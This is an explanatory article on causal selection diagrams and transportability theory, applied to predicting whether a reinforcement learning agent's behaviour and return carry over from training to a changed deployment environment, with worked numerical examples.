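# Selection Diagrams and Transportability for Reinforcement Learning Agents Deployed in Changed Environments

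## What is a selection diagram, and what question was it built to answer?

A selection diagram is a causal graph that represents two environments. Its arrows show which variables influence which others, and extra nodes mark where the two environments may work differently. Transportability theory uses these diagrams to determine when a causal quantity learned in one environment can be computed for the other. The theory comes from statistics and causal inference, where the two environments are usually populations of people. The same question arises for a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions to take, when its developers train it in a simulator and then deploy it elsewhere.

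Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists then both at the University of California, Los Angeles, built the theory for researchers who run an experiment in one population and want a causal conclusion about a second, which they can observe but not intervene in (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011, *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*). The existing literature on "external validity" consisted mostly of threats, or ways a result might fail to carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim wanted licensing assumptions, which are formal conditions that justify the transfer if they are true. Their examples are medical, but they remark that a robot trained by a simulator is in the same position when experiments in its new surroundings are costly or infeasible. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) state the theory more fully in *External Validity*, where they also suggest that threats had been more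 popular because citing a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism of it.

In a reinforcement learning problem, the state is the relevant information about the environment at a given moment, and the policy is the rule that determines which action to take, as *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2026) defines them. The agent receives an observation, which may be a partial or distorted view of the state. After each action, it also receives a numerical reward. The return is the total reward a policy collects, in expectation unless stated otherwise, and training searches for a policy with a high return. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns separate probability distributions to the initial state, the step from one state to the next, the observation and the reward. This separation suits a causal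 treatment because one distribution can change while the others stay the same.

### Causal models, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model consists of background variables, a probability distribution over them, a set of variables inside the model, and one function for each of these inside variables. The function sets its variable from the variable's direct causes and some background noise. Function and noise distribution together make up the variable's mechanism. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, use the example of schooling and pay. Let W stand for a person's social and economic circumstances, Z for years of education and Y for earnings:

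z = f_Z(w, u_Z)

y = f_Y(z, w, u_Y)

The u terms cover everything the model leaves out. In most applications the shapes of the two functions are unknown, and nobody needs to know them.

The causal graph shows only which variables depend on which, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows are W → Z, W → Y and Z → Y. A missing arrow is also an assumption. Leaving out W → Y, for example, would mean that circumstances make no difference to earnings once schooling and the noise term are fixed. A dashed, double-headed arc connects two variables that share an unmeasured cause, so an analyst with no data on W would draw one between schooling and earnings. The theory works with graphs that have no feedback loops.

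The do-operator represents an intervention by replacing one function in the model with a constant. Under do(z), every person receives z years of schooling whatever their circumstances, and the rest of the model stays the same. The resulting distribution of earnings, P(y | do(z)), generally differs from P(y | z), the distribution among people who happened to get z years. A randomized trial physically carries out this kind of intervention, because a coin flip determines the treatment in place of its usual causes.

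The gap between the two can be total. Suppose a hidden fair coin U determines X, so that X always equals U, and suppose Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ. An observer never sees Y = 1. An experimenter who sets X by hand sees it half the time. (An agent's policy is a gentler intervention than do(x), because it sets the action by a rule that responds to other variables. The theory covers such "soft" interventions too.)

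The last tool, d-separation, is a way to read independence off the graph. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables blocks a path in either of two ways:

- the path contains a node from the set that emits an arrow along the path;
- the path contains a collider, a node with two of the path's arrows pointing into it, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in the set.

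If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set in every model with that graph. In the chain rain → wet road → skidding, conditioning on the state of the road blocks the path. Once a driver knows the road is wet, learning that it rained does not change the probability of skidding. Conditioning on a collider has the opposite effect and can make independent variables dependent. For example, two coin flips are independent, but they become dependent once someone learns that at least one landed tails, because a head on the first then means a tail on the second.

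### The selection node

A selection diagram shows where two structural causal models with the same graph might differ. Here, one model describes the training environment and the other describes the deployment environment, whose quantities are written with a star. For each variable V whose function or noise distribution might differ between the models, the diagram adds a square selection node S and an arrow S → V to the shared graph. A mechanism is called marked if a selection node points at its variable, and unmarked otherwise.

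Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) places a selection node wherever a discrepancy exists, while the 2014 paper places one wherever a discrepancy might exist. The second definition is easier to use because a mechanism can be marked without showing that it has changed.

Leaving a variable without a selection node means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both environments, and every conclusion about deployment rests on assumptions of this kind. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, compare them to the assumptions represented by missing arrows in an ordinary causal graph, which allow an analyst to infer causal effects from passive data. An extra selection node therefore can't make a conclusion false, but it can make one impossible to draw. If every variable has a node, the two environments share no known mechanism,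 and the training data are of no use. The risk is in omitting a node that is needed, and Pearl and Bareinboim admit that deciding which nodes to omit takes more knowledge than drawing the graph of either environment alone.

Formally, the nodes work as a switch. Setting S to the value s* turns the model of the training environment into the model of the deployment environment:

P*(v | do(x)) = P(v | do(x), s*)

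A selection diagram is a notation that turns a question about two environments into a question about conditional independence in one graph, which d-separation can answer. The name can suggest selection bias, which occurs when the way people enter a study makes its sample unrepresentative. Pearl and Bareinboim represent selection bias with a different node, which has arrows pointing towards it.

The two environments must share a graph, but that graph can include arrows that exist in only one of them. If X influences Y in training but not in deployment, the analyst keeps the arrow from X to Y and adds S → Y, which allows for the possibility that Y does not depend on X in one environment. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016), which is about applying trial results to new populations, recommends including every node and arrow that occurs in either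 population's graph. This method fails if X causes Y in one environment and Y causes X in the other, because the combined graph would contain a loop.

### What it takes for a result to transport

In the basic setting, the analyst has passive observations and experimental results from the training environment, but only passive observations from the deployment environment. A causal quantity of the deployment environment, such as P*(y | do(x)), is transportable if it can be computed uniquely from these data and the selection diagram, meaning that any two models that fit the diagram and yield the same data also yield the same quantity. For an agent, *y* might be what follows an action. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names the distribution of the next state and reward, given the current state and do(action), as the quantity to transport.

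The definition is demanding because it covers every possible function and noise distribution. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a worst-case analysis and note that extra assumptions, for instance that some relationships are monotonic, could justify more transfers. The definition also assumes the distributions are known, so it doesn't account for errors from small samples.

A standard example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. Age (Z) influences whether people seek the treatment (X), and both age and treatment influence the outcome (Y). The only selection node points at age. No selection node points at the outcome, which amounts to assuming that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

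That assumption lets the age-specific results carry over, and its general form is called S-admissibility. A set of variables Z is S-admissible if Z and X together d-separate the selection nodes from Y in the graph without the arrows into X. Age (Z) is S-admissible because the only path from S to Y in that graph is S → Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. *Transportability without Graphs* (2025) still uses the same condition.

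The transport formula takes three steps. First, write the New York quantity with the switch and split it by age:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

Next comes Rule 1 of the do-calculus, a set of three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions with a do in them. Rule 1 allows an analyst to drop an observed variable from such an expression if it is d-separated from the outcome, given everything else in the condition, in the graph without the arrows into X. S-admissibility is exactly this requirement for s*, so the first factor becomes P(y | do(x), z), which the Los Angeles trial measured. Last, treatment does not change anyone's age, so do(x) drops out of the second factor (formally by Rule 3, which removes interventions that have no effect). What remains is P(z | s*), the age distribution of New York:

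P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Some invented numbers show the size of the correction. Suppose the treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of young patients and 60 per cent of old ones, and that Los Angeles is 70 per cent young and 30 per cent old. Treating everyone there gives a success rate of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32. New York is 40 per cent young and 60 per cent old, which gives 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.44. Calculating the New York rate required only a count of its residents by age, not a new trial there.

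Demographers have reweighted figures like this for a century, but reweighting is not right for every variable whose distribution has shifted, as Pearl and Bareinboim's second example shows. In that example, Z is language skill instead of age. Skill is correlated with age but has no effect on treatment or outcome, and age is not recorded. Suppose the invented numbers stay the same, with success rates of 0.2 for low skill and 0.6 for high skill, and shares that move from 70/30 to 40/60. If the shares moved only because New Yorkers of any given age have better language skills, the age distribution is the same in both cities. The success rate is then also the same, 0.32, and reweighting to 0.44 would be a mistake. The selection node in this diagram points at skill, and the empty set is S-admissible, so the trial result carries over without adjustment. The observed distributions of treatment,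 outcome and Z could be identical in both examples, and only the causal graph distinguishes them. This is why Pearl and Bareinboim insist that transportability is a causal notion and not a statistical one.

The formula also requires Z to be settled before the treatment. In the third example, Z is a biological marker that the treatment alters and that in turn affects the disease, and the cities differ in how the marker responds. The trial's marker-specific results still transport, but the weights must be P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of the marker under treatment in New York. If treatment and marker share no hidden cause, this distribution equals P*(z | x), which can be estimated from passive data. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* reports no convincing published case in which a medical effect transported only by adjusting for variables that the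 treatment had altered. Such variables are common in reinforcement learning, since most states an agent meets are partly the result of its own earlier actions.

### When the outcome's own mechanism is marked

If the selection node points at the outcome, no set of covariates can block the direct arrow S → Y, so no set is S-admissible. The rates of 0.2 and 0.6 are then known to hold only in Los Angeles. New York clinics might give half the dose and have rates of 0.1 and 0.3, or the treatment might have no effect there. The diagram is compatible with both possibilities, and a larger trial in Los Angeles would not help to choose between them.

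Data from New York would help, but how much it helps depends on whether X and Y have hidden common causes. They have none in the bare diagram X → Y ← S, so P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x) and passive records from New York are enough. Pearl and Bareinboim call this "trivially transportable". The term is a little loose, because the answer comes entirely from the new environment and uses nothing from the experiment.

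If X and Y also have an unobserved common cause, passive records are not enough either. This is the smallest diagram in which the effect does not transport, and Bareinboim and Pearl prove it with two models that use the hidden coin from earlier. In both models, X copies the coin U, and in training Y is 1 exactly when X and U differ. The models differ only in deployment, where Y is 1 exactly when X and U agree in the first model and always 1 in the second.

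| Probability that Y = 1 | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Training, passive observation | 0 | 0 |
| Training, experiment on X | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Deployment, passive observation | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment, do(X = 1) | 1/2 | 1 |

The first three rows contain all the data the analyst can have, and they are the same for both models. The fourth row gives the effect the analyst wants to know, which differs between the models, so no formula can recover it from these data. To determine the effect, someone has to intervene in the deployment environment or defend a further assumption that rules out one of the models. (The last line of the published proof swaps the two models' values for the effect, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

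The position of a mark therefore matters more than the number of marks. A node that points only at X does not stop the effect of X from transporting. If New York doctors prescribe the treatment more freely, do(x) overrides their habits. But an effect can fail to transport even when the outcome is unmarked. Bareinboim and Pearl give an example in which the marked variable lies upstream of the outcome and shares a hidden cause with the treatment. Checking such cases by eye is unreliable in all but small graphs, and their paper gives an algorithm that returns a transport formula whenever one exists.

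## How is a shift between training and deployment drawn for an agent?

An agent acts many times, and each action changes the state in which it takes the next one. A graph with one node for the state and one for the action would therefore contain a loop, which the theory does not allow. Researchers avoid the loop by giving every variable a separate copy for each time step, which they call unrolling the process. The state at step 1 then influences the action at step 1, both influence the state at step 2, and no arrow points back in time.

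The letter S already stands for selection nodes, so let X_t be the state at step t. A_t is the action, which takes the place of the treatment in the medical examples, and R_t is the reward. If the agent sees the whole state, three mechanisms generate each step:

x_{t+1} = f_X(x_t, a_t, u_X)

a_t = π(x_t, u_A)

r_t = f_R(x_t, a_t, u_R)

Here π is the policy, and u_A represents any randomness in the choice of action. The first state, X_1, has its own mechanism because it has no earlier state to depend on. This is a Markov decision process, which means that, given the current state and action, earlier ones don't affect what comes next.

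Many agents observe only part of the state. A robot's camera, for example, shows the front of a box but not its weight. The graph then needs an observation node, O_t, with the mechanism o_t = f_O(x_t, u_O), and the arrow into the action A_t comes from O_t instead of X_t. If the policy has memory, arrows also run into A_t from earlier observations.

An unseen state is a hidden common cause of the observation and the reward, and it also affects later steps. In *Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks*, Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà (2016) extended the do-calculus to processes that repeat over time. They call a hidden cause static if its effects fall within one time step, as when the weather affects traffic on two roads on the same day, and dynamic if its effects fall on different steps. A robot's unseen state is dynamic, because the weight of a box matters at every step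 until the robot puts it down. For agents, their way of drawing a process is more useful than their transport algorithm, because they spell out the algorithm only for static hidden causes and assume that all interventions happen in one time step, whereas a policy intervenes at every step.

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes a state that the agent can't see from a hidden confounder, which influences both the choice of action and its result. If the agent's choice depends only on its observations, an analyst who has those observations can still work out the action's effect, but a hidden confounder prevents this. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, give the example of a driver who brakes in response to unrecorded road or weather conditions that also affect the chance of an accident. Developers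 can usually log every input to their own agent's policy, so their graph needs no dashed arc into the action, but a graph for records of human decisions often needs one.

### Where a selection node can point

Selection nodes work the same way in an unrolled graph as in any other. *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2020) mentions a rover that learns to dig for rocks in the California desert before going to Mars. Four mechanisms of the rover's environment could differ between the two places. For each mechanism, the table gives one invented difference for the rover and one for a software agent that handles refund requests.

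| Marked variable | Rover | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, X_1 | It starts on rougher ground | A different mix of requests comes in |
| Transition, X_{t+1} | Lower gravity changes how far a turn of the wheels carries it | The payment system rejects refunds that the test system accepted |
| Observation, O_t | Dust changes how the same rock looks to the camera | The same order record has a new format |
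| Reward, R_t | Mission scientists value rocks that the trainers ignored | The company no longer counts a partial refund as a solved case |

A selection node on the initial state affects only how an episode starts. Later steps follow the same laws as in training, so a rover in training and one in deployment that start from the same state face the same probabilities from then on.

A selection node on the transition repeats at every step. Blondel and colleagues call a process time-invariant if the probabilities of the next step, given the current one, are the same at all times. Their example is planetary motion, whose laws stay the same as the planets move. A time-invariant process uses the same transition mechanism at every step, so if that mechanism differs in deployment, it differs at every step. Suppose a warehouse robot slips with probability 0.02 per step in the simulator and 0.05 per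 step on the real floor. Over 50 steps, its chance of never slipping is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, in the simulator and 0.95^50, or about 0.08, on the floor.

Selection nodes need not cover every step if the laws vary over time. In one of the paper's numerical examples, road traffic follows one set of transition probabilities from Monday to Friday and another at weekends. If two cities differed only in their weekend traffic, the selection nodes would belong only on the weekend steps. Changing the length of a step also changes the transition mechanism. Even on the same floor, more happens between actions when a controller acts ten times a second than when it acts fifty times a second.

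An analyst can draw one selection node per step or a single node with arrows into all the steps. The d-separation tests give the same result either way, because they depend on whether there is an open path from any selection node to the outcome.

Selection nodes on the observation and the reward usually repeat for the same reason. A node on the observation marks a change only in what the policy receives, and the world still responds to each action as before. The change can still affect which states the agent visits. If dust makes the rover mistake a flat rock for a hole, it takes a different route and reaches different states, even though no selection node points at the transition. A variable without a selection node can therefore have a different distribution in deployment, as long as its mechanism stays the same.

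When a deployed agent receives no reward signal, as is the case for many, R_t stands for the score that the developers, or whoever the agent works for, would give to what it does. A selection node on R_t means that the same action in the same state may deserve a different score in deployment than in training. Liao and colleagues treat this kind of change separately from a change in the situations an agent meets because, in a one-step problem where the agent fully observes its situation, only a change in the reward mechanism can alter which action is best in that situation.

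Sometimes developers know where the selection nodes belong because they made the changes themselves. In curriculum learning, an agent practises on simplified tasks before it faces the real one. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (2025) describes practice tasks for the puzzle game Sokoban made by editing the target task's functions or noise distributions. Its diagrams mark these changes with an "edit indicator", which serves as a selection node. Developers who simulate a real warehouse have no such list of edits, so they have to justify leaving out each node.

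### When a hidden cause changes

A single change can require several selection nodes. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, imagine using data from heart patients in Houston to choose treatments in Boston. The cities differ only in how common certain hidden factors are, such as diet and physical activity. Because these factors influence both blood pressure and the use of a diabetes drug, the diagram has a selection node on each of those two variables.

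The hidden factors, diet and activity, are part of the noise for both blood pressure and the drug, so a change in their distribution changes both mechanisms. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) says that the diagram must represent how a changed hidden cause affects every mechanism it enters. The health outcome's mechanism stays unmarked in the paper's example because diet and activity affect the outcome only through blood pressure and the drug.

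Suppose damp air fogs a robot's camera and makes the floor slippery, and nobody measures humidity. If the deployment warehouse is damper than the training one, selection nodes belong on both the observation and the transition. An engineer who notices the foggy images and marks only the camera has wrongly assumed that the floor behaves as it did in training. If the engineer measures humidity, it becomes a variable with arrows into the observation and the transition, and a single selection node on humidity replaces the other two.

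### The action node

When developers copy a frozen policy from one environment to the other, its function from observations to actions and the distribution of its internal randomness stay the same, so no selection node points at A_t. The developers can make sure that the policy stays the same, but if they leave out a selection node for one of the environment's mechanisms, they are assuming that the mechanism does too.

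The action needs no selection node if the developers deploy the same program they trained. It gets one if they change the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choices are, or add a filter that blocks some actions. Memory alone does not add a selection node. A policy that remembers its last few steps may start to move more carefully after slipping twice, but the function from its whole history to its next action is the same as in training.

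If the policy's parameters keep changing after deployment, the same history can lead to a different action than the trained policy would have taken, so the graph needs a selection node, S → A_t, at each step where the policy may have changed. An analyst who knows the learning rule can draw a more detailed graph by making the parameters a variable at each step, with arrows from past observations, actions and rewards. The learning rule is then a separate mechanism, and it needs no selection node if the developers don't change it.

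The choice of training data also matters. A policy changes during training and often takes random actions to explore, so training logs record the behavior of many earlier policies. Test runs of the finished policy in the training environment record only that policy's behavior. Liao and colleagues use logs from two source environments, and the past decision rule in each may differ from the rule they want to deploy. Their unrolled diagram therefore allows for selection nodes on the action at every step for both sources. The first source may also differ from deployment in a side variable that the action does not affect, and the second may differ in the state and reward mechanisms.

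A selection node on the logged action is less serious than it looks, because the new policy replaces the old decision rule, just as do(x) overrode the prescribing habits of New York doctors. Correa and Bareinboim use two kinds of square to separate policies from other differences. In one of their examples, three hospitals give two treatments in sequence. One hospital randomizes the first treatment and gives the second only to patients who got the first, while another considers a secondary illness when choosing the second treatment. Hollow squares stand for these treatment policies, and filled squares stand for differences between the hospitals' patients. A frozen policy has the same hollow square in training and deployment, so only the filled squares represent the shift.

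### An example with two cues

A small example shows how a policy can stay the same while its results change. A prize is on the left or the right with equal probability, and K is its side. The agent can't see the prize, but it has two cues. A sensor reading O shows the correct side with probability 0.8 in both environments. A marker M, such as a painted arrow, matches K with probability q, which is 0.95 in training and 0.5 in deployment. The errors of the two cues are independent. The agent picks a side, A, and receives a reward Y, which is 1 if A = K and 0 otherwise.

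The arrows are:

- K → O and K → M, because the prize's position influences both cues;
- O → A and M → A, because the policy may use both cues;
- K → Y and A → Y, because the reward depends on whether the two sides match;
- S → M, because the marker's reliability differs.

This is a single-step decision process. K is the hidden initial state, and the two cues make up the observation, so the selection node marks one part of it.

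The best policy in training always follows the marker. When the cues agree, they lead to the same action, so only disagreements matter. The marker is right and the sensor wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the reverse has probability 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The marker is therefore right in 0.19/0.23, or about 83 per cent, of disagreements. Always following the marker earns 0.95, compared with 0.8 for the sensor.

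Looking at each cue separately does not reveal the change. The marker points left half the time in both environments because the prize is on the left half the time and the marker's errors are symmetrical. An agent that follows the marker therefore also goes left half the time in both, even though the marker carries no information about the prize's location after the change. Park and Lee warn that equal distributions of the individual observed variables do not establish that a mechanism is the same.

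### What "behavior carries over" can mean

The question of whether an agent's behavior will carry over to deployment may mean at least four different things, and the answers can differ for the same agent. These meanings are easier to tell apart when written as queries.

**The same action for the same observation.** In the two-cue example this is

P*(a | o, m) = P(a | o, m)

For a frozen policy, the equation holds trivially because both sides equal π(a | o, m). The graph gives the same result, since conditioning on M blocks the path S → M → A. Conditioning on M also opens S → M ← K, because M is a collider there, but K connects to the action only through O or Y. The path through O is blocked because O is also conditioned on, and the path through Y is blocked because Y is a collider that is not conditioned on. For a policy with memory, the condition must include everything the policy remembers.

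The equation describes the program, so it can hold even for observations that are missing from the training data. If the rover meets a landscape unlike any in training, an analyst cannot estimate P(a | o) from the training records. The program still returns some action, and it would have returned the same one on Earth given the same image.

**The same return.** Correa and Bareinboim's notation puts the policy after a semicolon, so E[Y; π] is the expected reward when π chooses the action. The query is whether

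E*[Y; π] = E[Y; π]

The marker-following policy's return falls from 0.95 in training to 0.5 in deployment, while the sensor-following policy earns 0.8 in both. A return can differ between training and deployment and still be transportable, just as the treatment's success rate was transportable from Los Angeles to New York even though it differed between the two cities.

**The same rank among policies.** Suppose π does at least as well in training as some alternative π′ that receives the same observations. The query is whether it still does in deployment:

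if E[Y; π] ≥ E[Y; π′], then E*[Y; π] ≥ E*[Y; π′]

A policy that was best in training stays best if this holds for every alternative. A policy's rank can change without its return changing, and vice versa. The sensor-following policy keeps its return of 0.8 but moves ahead of the marker-following policy. If the marker's reliability had fallen only to 0.85, the marker-following policy would have lost some return but stayed best.

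**The same goal.** This is the hardest of the four to write down, because a goal is not a variable in the environment. One way is to let g be a rule that scores outcomes, and to say that a policy pursues g in an environment if no other policy with the same observations gets a higher expected score. The query is then whether a rule that the policy pursues in training is also one that it pursues in deployment:

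E[g; π] ≥ E[g; π′] for every π′, and E*[g; π] ≥ E*[g; π′] for every π′

One candidate goal scores 1 for choosing the prize's side, and another scores 1 for choosing the marker's side. The marker-following policy pursues both goals in training but only the second in deployment. Choosing the marker's side is therefore a proxy goal, meaning one that goes with the intended goal in training and that an agent may pursue instead.

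This definition is weak because a rule that gives every outcome the same score passes the test for any policy, so the query means little until someone names the candidate goals. The definition also doesn't cover what happens inside the agent. An agent might be heading for the marker for its own sake, or it might be looking for the prize with an outdated estimate of the marker's reliability. These faults have different remedies, but as long as the policy is frozen, they produce the same action for every pair of cues.

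Much of the confusion about deployment comes from using these meanings interchangeably. A developer who checks that the agent still takes the same actions given the same inputs has confirmed only that the agent was copied correctly. In the two-cue example, the agent passes that check even though its return falls to what it would get by choosing with a coin toss.

### What the diagram cannot show

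A selection node doesn't show how large a shift is or how likely it is. The arrow S → M is the same whether the marker's reliability in deployment is 0.94, 0.5 or 0.05. At 0.94, the shift would hardly matter. At 0.05, the marker would be exactly as informative as in training, but a policy would have to go the opposite way to benefit.

The environments also need the same variables. Park and Lee assume that all environments have the same observed variables, each with the same possible values. Liao and colleagues assume the same sets of situations, actions and rewards in their one-step setting, but they note that a simulator may omit mechanisms that matter in deployment. For example, a warehouse robot might train in a simulator without people and then work among them.

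An analyst who thinks of the people can add them to the graph. The number of people nearby becomes a variable that is always zero in training, with a selection node pointing to it and an arrow from it into the transition. This is legitimate because the range of possible values has to be the same in both environments, but the values that actually occur can differ. The analyst still can't learn from the training data how the robot's movements turn out near people, because the data include no situations with a person nearby.

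If nobody thinks to include the people in the diagram, their effect becomes part of the transition's noise term. The diagram is still correct if the transition has a selection node for some other reason, such as a slippery floor. Without that node the diagram is wrong, and the drawing doesn't show the error. The notation can represent a suspected difference, but finding the differences is a separate task.

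New actions cause a similar problem. If a software agent gets a tool in deployment that it did not have in training, its set of possible actions changes. An analyst can include the tool in the shared set of actions as one that never occurred in training, but the training data contain no examples of what happens when the agent uses it.

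## When can a frozen policy's return in deployment be computed?

The developers of a frozen policy know it exactly because they have the program, but they don't know how the mechanisms of the new environment will respond to its actions. To compute the policy's return in deployment, an analyst has to determine which of those mechanisms affect that return and whether the available data cover them.

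### Policies as soft interventions

Few policies always take the same action, as do(a) would require. Correa and Bareinboim allow four kinds of intervention on a variable. An idle intervention leaves the variable's mechanism unchanged, and an atomic one is do(x). Conditional and stochastic interventions are both soft. A conditional intervention sets the variable by a fixed function of other variables, while a stochastic one draws it from a probability distribution that depends on them. A robot controller that always takes its highest-scoring action is a conditional intervention, and a software agent that samples its next step is a stochastic one.

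The new rule may use different inputs from the rule it replaces, but no input can be a consequence of the action, and the rule's randomness must be independent of everything else in the model. A program that reads logged inputs and a random number generator meets these conditions, but they fail if a human operator overrides the program because of something that nobody records.

Correa and Bareinboim's first theorem reduces any such policy to fixed actions. Draw the graph with the policy in place, and let D contain the outcome Y and all its ancestors, which are the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to Y. For a single action A, the theorem is

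P*(y; π) = Σ P*(d | do(a)) π(a | inputs)

Here d stands for the values of all the variables in D except A, and the sum runs over every value except y. The first factor is the joint distribution of everything that matters to the outcome when the action is fixed at a. The second is the probability that the policy chooses a, which comes from the program. If there are several actions, do(a) fixes all of them and the formula has one policy factor for each. By the theorem, the policy's effect is transportable if and only if the first factor is.

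Because the first factor covers all of D and not only Y, a policy can be harder to transport than the fixed actions it chooses from. In the two-cue example, an agent that always goes left, or always goes right, finds the prize half the time in both environments, however unreliable the marker becomes. P*(y | do(a)) therefore transports for both actions. An agent that follows the marker chooses between the same two actions, but its return depends on how often it goes to the side with the prize, which changes with the marker's reliability.

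### Two policies in the same environment

The theorem gives different results for the two simple policies from the two-cue example. Suppose that in training the developers record K, the side on which they hide the prize.

If the agent follows the sensor, no arrow runs from the marker M to the action, so M is not an ancestor of the reward. The theorem leaves M out, along with its selection node. The remaining mechanisms are all unmarked:

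E*[Y; π] = Σ P(k) P(o | k) P(Y = 1 | A = o, k) = 0.8

No factor has a star, so the training data alone determine the answer. The developers don't need to know anything about the marker in deployment, including whether it is still there.

If the agent follows the marker, the sensor drops out instead:

E*[Y; π] = Σ P(k) P*(m | k) P(Y = 1 | A = m, k) = q

The middle factor has a star because the marker's mechanism is marked, so this factor has to come from deployment. The return is then q, the marker's reliability in deployment. An analyst can get q directly by comparing the marker with the prize's true side in deployment, and can sometimes estimate it without seeing K.

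Computing the return of a policy that uses both cues also requires q, but the return is less sensitive to it. Suppose the agent goes left only when both cues point left. It succeeds with probability 0.8q when the prize is on the left and 1 − 0.2(1 − q) when it is on the right, which averages to (0.8 + q)/2. The return falls from 0.875 in training to 0.65 in deployment.

Whether the return transports depends on which inputs the policy uses, not only on the environment, since the selection node is the same for all three policies. An analyst should therefore draw arrows into the action only from inputs that can change it. A trained neural network may receive the marker as an input without using it. An analyst who then draws M → A will wrongly conclude that the return, which is 0.8, doesn't transport. Developers can check whether the policy uses the marker by changing it in logged inputs and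 seeing whether the action ever changes.

### Combining several sources

The factors of a transport formula can come from different sources. Correa and Bareinboim hope that their rover will need little trial and error on Mars because it can reuse what it learned in the desert. They don't work out a formula for the rover, but the theorem shows what reuse would involve. For example, if the camera works the same way in both places, the observation factor could come from the desert, the factor for wheel movement from a low-gravity test rig, and the factor for the mix of terrain from images taken on earlier missions.

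They do work out a formula for their example with three hospitals. One hospital wants to predict survival, Y, under a new protocol π for the two treatments, X1 and X2, when the secondary illness, Z, may appear between them. The other two have run controlled studies. The survival mechanism may differ at hospital 1, and the mechanism of the secondary illness may differ at hospital 2. With superscripts for the two hospitals, the formula is

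P*(y; π) = Σ P²(y | x1, x2) P¹(z | x1) π(x2 | x1, z) π(x1)

where the sum runs over x1, z and x2. From right to left, the factors are:

- π(x1), the probability that the new protocol gives the first treatment;
- π(x2 | x1, z), the probability that it gives the second treatment to a patient with this history;
- P¹(z | x1), the frequency of the secondary illness after the first treatment, which comes from hospital 1 because Z is unmarked there;
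- P²(y | x1, x2), the survival rate for each combination of treatments, which comes from hospital 2 because Y is unmarked there.

The way each hospital chose its treatments matters too. In ordinary practice, the first treatment and the secondary illness share a hidden cause, and so do the second treatment and survival. Hospital 1 randomized the first treatment, so its illness rates reflect the treatment and not the kind of patient who usually gets it. Hospital 2 chose the second treatment by a known rule based on recorded facts, which does the same for its survival rates. (The survival factor leaves out z because, in this graph, the secondary illness affects survival only through the choice of second treatment.)

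Suppose the new protocol gives everyone the first treatment and reserves the scarce second treatment for patients with the secondary illness. In this invented example, 30 per cent of patients at hospital 1 develop the illness after the first treatment, and survival at hospital 2 is 0.9 with both treatments and 0.6 with the first alone. Predicted survival is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. If the illness rate at hospital 2 were 60 per cent, using only that hospital's data would wrongly give 0.78. Pooling the two hospitals' records would also be wrong, because it would mix illness rates and survival rates that apply to the new hospital with ones that may not.

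A source can also provide experiments that can't be run at the deployment site. For example, developers can drive a simulated robot off a ledge a thousand times without damaging a real one. Park and Lee allow for such experiments in their account of decision-making across environments.

Hidden causes limit how freely an analyst can combine factors. In another of Correa and Bareinboim's examples, a city plans to let some house buyers borrow a larger share of the price and wants to predict repayment. It can do so using its own records and data from two other cities, one of which has a different mix of properties. The other, which supplies the repayment factor, has the same mix as the planning city. If both cities' mixes differed from the planning city's, the prediction would no longer transport, even though the repayment mechanism is unmarked everywhere and the planning city knows its own mix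 of properties.

The reason is that property and repayment share a hidden cause. This makes the property variable a collider between its selection node and that cause, so conditioning on property opens a path from the selection node to repayment. People who buy the same kind of house in the two cities may therefore differ in some unrecorded way that affects how they repay.

### Many steps

For an agent that acts repeatedly and sees the whole state, the probability of a run is a product of factors:

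P*(x_1) π(a_1 | x_1) P*(x_2 | x_1, a_1) π(a_2 | x_2) P*(x_3 | x_2, a_2) …

Each step also has a reward factor, P*(r_t | x_t, a_t). The star can be dropped from any factor whose mechanism is unmarked. The policy factors have no star because the policy is frozen.

If only the initial state is marked, the star stays on the first factor alone. The initial state is then S-admissible, like age in the Los Angeles trial, and the analyst has only to reweight. Let V(x_1) be the policy's average return in training runs that start from x_1. Then

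E*[return; π] = Σ P*(x_1) V(x_1)

Suppose a rover's average return is 10 when it starts on smooth ground and 4 when it starts on rough ground. If 20 per cent of training runs start on rough ground, the average training return is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. If 60 per cent of deployment runs start on rough ground, the average deployment return is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. The developers can compute this from a survey of the starting ground in deployment, without new runs.

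A marked transition is harder to handle because its factor appears at every step. Blondel and colleagues put the transition probabilities in a matrix T, so the distribution after t steps is T applied t times to the initial distribution. With the policy built into the matrix, deployment replaces T with T*. Reweighting training runs by their starting state cannot correct for this change, so someone has to measure the transitions in deployment.

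Developers can estimate the transition probabilities in deployment from another controller's records of states, actions and next states, provided that its choices depended only on recorded information and that it tried the relevant actions. They can then calculate the return by combining these records with the reward mechanism from training and their own policy. Running the policy in deployment would give the return directly, but developers who want the number before release can't do that.

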